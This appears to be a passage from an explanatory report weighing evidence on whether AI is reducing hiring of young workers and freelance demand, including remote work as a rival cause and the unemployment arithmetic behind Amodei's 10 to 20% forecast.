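The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI, but employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. A drop in hiring caused by AI would still count as displacement.

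Some of the evidence points specifically to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell where delegation was common, and the effect weakened with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where people mostly worked with Claude. Higher interest rates alone would probably not produce this pattern.

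The result is less secure once the economists allow for other differences between occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, they compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths, using firms with records back to 2018. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors:

| Adjusted for | Growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed | Range |
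|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half. The education result could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates' job prospects, or that AI replaces the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The economists found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. With all three adjustments, the estimate is consistent with either a large AI effect or none.

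The study has other weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the authors' summary of the study's new version, adds that the estimates that adjust for each firm's hiring now depend more on how they are calculated. The authors call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

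Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as the first version appeared. But the finding doesn't depend on one data set. Other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Those studies could have the same weakness, though, if they also rely on exposure rankings.

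### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many researchers have blamed AI for the effects of remote work. They assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI were largely the ones people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians are near the bottom.

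Estimated separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict the same decline in the junior share of new hires. By 2025, that share had fallen about five percentage points more in occupations that were two standard deviations more exposed. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors, so their evidence includes what employers offered as well as ratings of what people could do from home.

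Lambert and Schindler's explanation is that hiring a junior is partly an investment. Suppose a fully trained employee is worth $100,000 to a firm, after pay, over her time there. A trainee brings in $5,000 a year more than she costs and takes four years on average to train. Each year 15% of trainees leave, and the firm discounts future income at 5%. In Lambert and Schindler's model, the trainee is then worth about $67,000. If remote work stretches her training to five years and the extra supervision uses up the $5,000, her value falls to $50,000. The firm then has more reason to hire someone experienced, even if AI can do none of the trainee's work.

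The share of new hires who are junior began falling in early 2022 and was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released, according to the essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. ChatGPT can't have caused that part of the decline.

However, when the Stanford economists adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap narrowed only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The two studies also measure different outcomes. If an occupation shrank by a fifth at every level of seniority, youth employment in it would fall sharply, but the junior share of new hires would not change. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, while the Stanford gap kept widening until at least June 2026, when remote work was no longer new. Remote work probably explains much of the early fall in junior hiring, but it is a less convincing explanation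 for the recent widening. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

A separate study by the economist Joshua Mask also points to remote work. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, while exposure to AI has no consistent negative effect. His result on pay doesn't conflict with the Stanford study, which found that employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people and changed base pay little.

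### Why unemployment figures can miss the gap

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, summarises a July essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, based on 18 months of the company's research. McCrory reported that unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. He explained this by AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities, as the government's list of occupations included none in which Claude handled every task. He didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

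McCrory and the Stanford economists can both be right. Official figures classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job doesn't raise the unemployment rate of programmers, even if she has spent a year looking for programming work. If she takes a job in a restaurant, she no longer counts as unemployed. McCrory's comparison would detect programmers losing their jobs but could easily miss employers who had stopped hiring new programmers.

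Job advertisements might show that sooner. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'* mentions a Federal Reserve study that found no evidence that AI drove the overall slowdown in US job postings after the pandemic recovery. This is another reason to doubt a broad effect, but an economy-wide total reveals little about one age group in one set of occupations.

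### Freelance work as an early indicator

Freelance markets should react to AI sooner than ordinary employment. A client who no longer needs a writer can stop placing orders, without dismissing anyone or waiting for someone to retire. Many of the jobs are also small and easy to check. A shop owner who pays $50 for a blog post can read the AI's version in two minutes and loses little if it is mediocre. By the delegation rule, she can therefore hand the work to AI long before a law firm could.

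The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes one of the earliest large studies. The researchers followed 1.4 million listings on a major platform from July 2021 to July 2023 and compared work that AI could easily automate with manual-intensive work. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) reports that demand for writing fell roughly 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's release. That figure probably comes from the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

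Several counts cover later years. The Chinese technology site Huxiu cites figures from the data firm Vollna on Upwork, the largest freelance platform. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* covers the Polish platform Useme. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers.

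| Market and period | Change in demand | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A major platform, up to July 2023 | Easily automated work down 21% relative to manual work | The Decoder |
| Upwork, 2021 to March 2026 | Most exposed categories down about 7% after ChatGPT | SmarterArticles |
| Upwork, 2025 | Writing down 32%, IT and networking 27%, translation 20% | Huxiu |
| Upwork, first half of 2026 | Entry-level projects down 29%, all projects 19% | Huxiu |
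| Useme, year to September 2026 | Copywriting down 12%, translation 14%; graphics up 4%, video up more than two thirds | Rzeczpospolita |

Demand for writing and translation fell in every count that reports them separately, but the raw declines overstate AI's effect. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork is also losing customers because changes to Google's search engine send it fewer visitors. If entry-level projects had fallen only as fast as the whole market in early 2026, there would have been about 14% more of them. That 14% is a better estimate of the extra harm to beginners than the headline 29%, though AI may also have caused some of the market-wide decline.

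Spending has fallen less than the number of jobs. IT Business Net reports that Fiverr, another platform, had 2.4 million active buyers in September 2026, down from 3.3 million a year earlier, while the average buyer spent 12.9% more. Together, these figures imply that total spending fell by about 18%. On Upwork, Siddiq and Zhang found that a freelancer's education, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Skilled freelancers can therefore lose some of their advantage even where work is still plentiful.

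OpenAI and Upwork present the change more favourably in their joint report of November 2026, which finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets, involve more work and combine skills in new ways. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that AI and freelancers complement each other, because OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns fees on freelancers' work. They are also business partners, and Upwork offers an app inside ChatGPT that lets users find freelancers.

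Their claim about growth is plausible for part of the market. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so the total paid for such work rose by about 65%. But Upwork told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, and it cut its 2026 revenue forecast on the assumption of "a heightened pace of AI-related automation". These statements deserve more weight than the optimistic findings in its research, because they run against the company's interest in attracting freelancers and shareholders.

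Freelance markets are the clearest case so far of AI replacing paid work. They are a less certain guide to office employment, because a company usually can't divide a bookkeeper's job into small tasks and buy each one separately. Losses are most likely to spread first to employees whose work already resembles a series of such tasks.

### The path to 10 or 20% unemployment

Amodei's prediction of 10 to 20% unemployment runs out in May 2030. The newest official rate, 4.0% for November 2026, leaves three and a half years for a rise of between 6 and 16 percentage points. That means 1.7 to 4.6 points a year if the rise begins immediately, and more if it begins later:

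| When unemployment starts to rise | Annual rise needed to reach 10% | Annual rise needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points |
| November 2027 | 2.4 points | 6.4 points |
| November 2028 | 4.0 points | 10.7 points |

In the financial crisis, the unemployment rate rose from 5.0% in December 2007 to 10.0% in October 2009, or about 2.7 points a year. Starting now, unemployment would reach Amodei's lower figure of 10% in time if it rose more slowly than that for almost twice as long. At the pace of the financial crisis, the rise would have to start by about March 2028. To reach 20%, unemployment would have to rise about 1.7 times as fast as in the crisis for almost twice as long, starting now. It rose faster than that in the Great Depression, from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933, or more than 5 points a year. It rose faster still during the lockdowns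 of spring 2020, to almost 15% within two months, but most of that rise reversed within a year.

IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* puts the labour force at 170.5 million, of whom about 6.9 million are unemployed. At an unemployment rate of 10%, about 17 million people would be unemployed, an increase of 10 million, and at 20%, about 34 million would be. To reach 10%, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by almost 3 million a year. The finance chiefs in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey expected AI to reduce employment by about half a million jobs in 2026.

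Current figures do not look like the start of such a rise. Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November, and new claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. Employers had 1.09 openings for every unemployed person. But these figures are only weak evidence against the slow end of Amodei's range, because 10% is still arithmetically possible and the unemployment rate showed no sign of the 2008 crisis or the pandemic years in advance.

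The other part of his prediction, the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, is closer to what the Stanford economists measure. If their 19% gap kept widening at the past year's pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That would be a serious loss for young workers, but less than half. The economists also measure the gap relative to other young people, and only part of it is a fall in the number of jobs.

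### How low unemployment can hide displacement

The national unemployment rate is a poor measure of job losses among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and somewhat over half of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap and every young person affected became unemployed, the national rate would rise by only about one percentage point. The actual rise would be smaller because many of them find other work or stay in education.

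A shrinking labour force also hides weak hiring. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, yet unemployment fell because 178,000 people left the labour force. Because of retirements and the crackdown on immigration, the economy now needs few or no new jobs to keep the rate steady. The labour force was about a million people smaller than a year before. If those million people had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would have been about 4.6%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the rate could fall from 4.5% without employers wanting more workers.

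Building AI can also create jobs, even if using it later eliminates others. The Los Angeles Times credits the investment boom with increasing blue-collar hiring, and construction firms and factories together added 21,000 jobs in November. The blue-collar jobs the boom created would disappear if it ended, whether or not AI had begun replacing accountants by then.

The data also lag behind the technology. ADP's records end in June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and employers usually take months or years to reorganise around a new model. Some forecasts even predict low unemployment at this stage. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told an interviewer that superhuman AI could arrive around the end of 2027, and that workers would lose today's jobs and move briefly into new ones before almost no work was left for them. Low unemployment in 2026 neither refutes nor supports his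 forecast.

Low unemployment also doesn't prove that AI's unreliability protects jobs. Companies might be keeping their staff because AI makes too many mistakes, because they haven't tried it, because it costs too much, or because cheaper services attract more customers. Any of these would leave the unemployment rate unchanged. To separate them, researchers would have to record how often AI's work failed and compare similar firms that adopted it to different degrees. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Lambert and Schindler, made such a comparison by linking surveys of AI use to official employment records. It found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, but it didn't measure error rates, and the tools it covered are now old.

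Exposure rankings estimate what AI could do or what people ask it to do, but not whether employers rely on its answers. Two insurers with the same mix of occupations would have the same exposure even if one had automated half its claims and the other had banned chatbots.

Displacement would probably appear first as a fall in junior hiring at firms that use AI heavily, while those firms' output held steady or grew. A fall in both hiring and output would look more like an ordinary downturn. To rule out remote work and education as causes, researchers would compare those juniors with others who have similar degrees and can also work from home, but whose tasks AI does badly. The shortfall in hiring would later spread to older workers. The main Stanford sample shows a faint sign of that spread, as employment of people aged 26 to 30 has grown about seven points less in the most exposed fifth of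 occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for education and remote work almost eliminates that difference.

Dismissals of experienced staff would come next, and the national unemployment rate would rise last. Even then, the cause may be hard to identify. In early December 2026, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days, and possibly again in January, to bring down inflation. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics predicts slower job growth in the first half of 2027 because of both higher interest rates and companies' use of AI. If unemployment rises in 2027, the national rate alone won't show whether AI or higher interest rates caused it.
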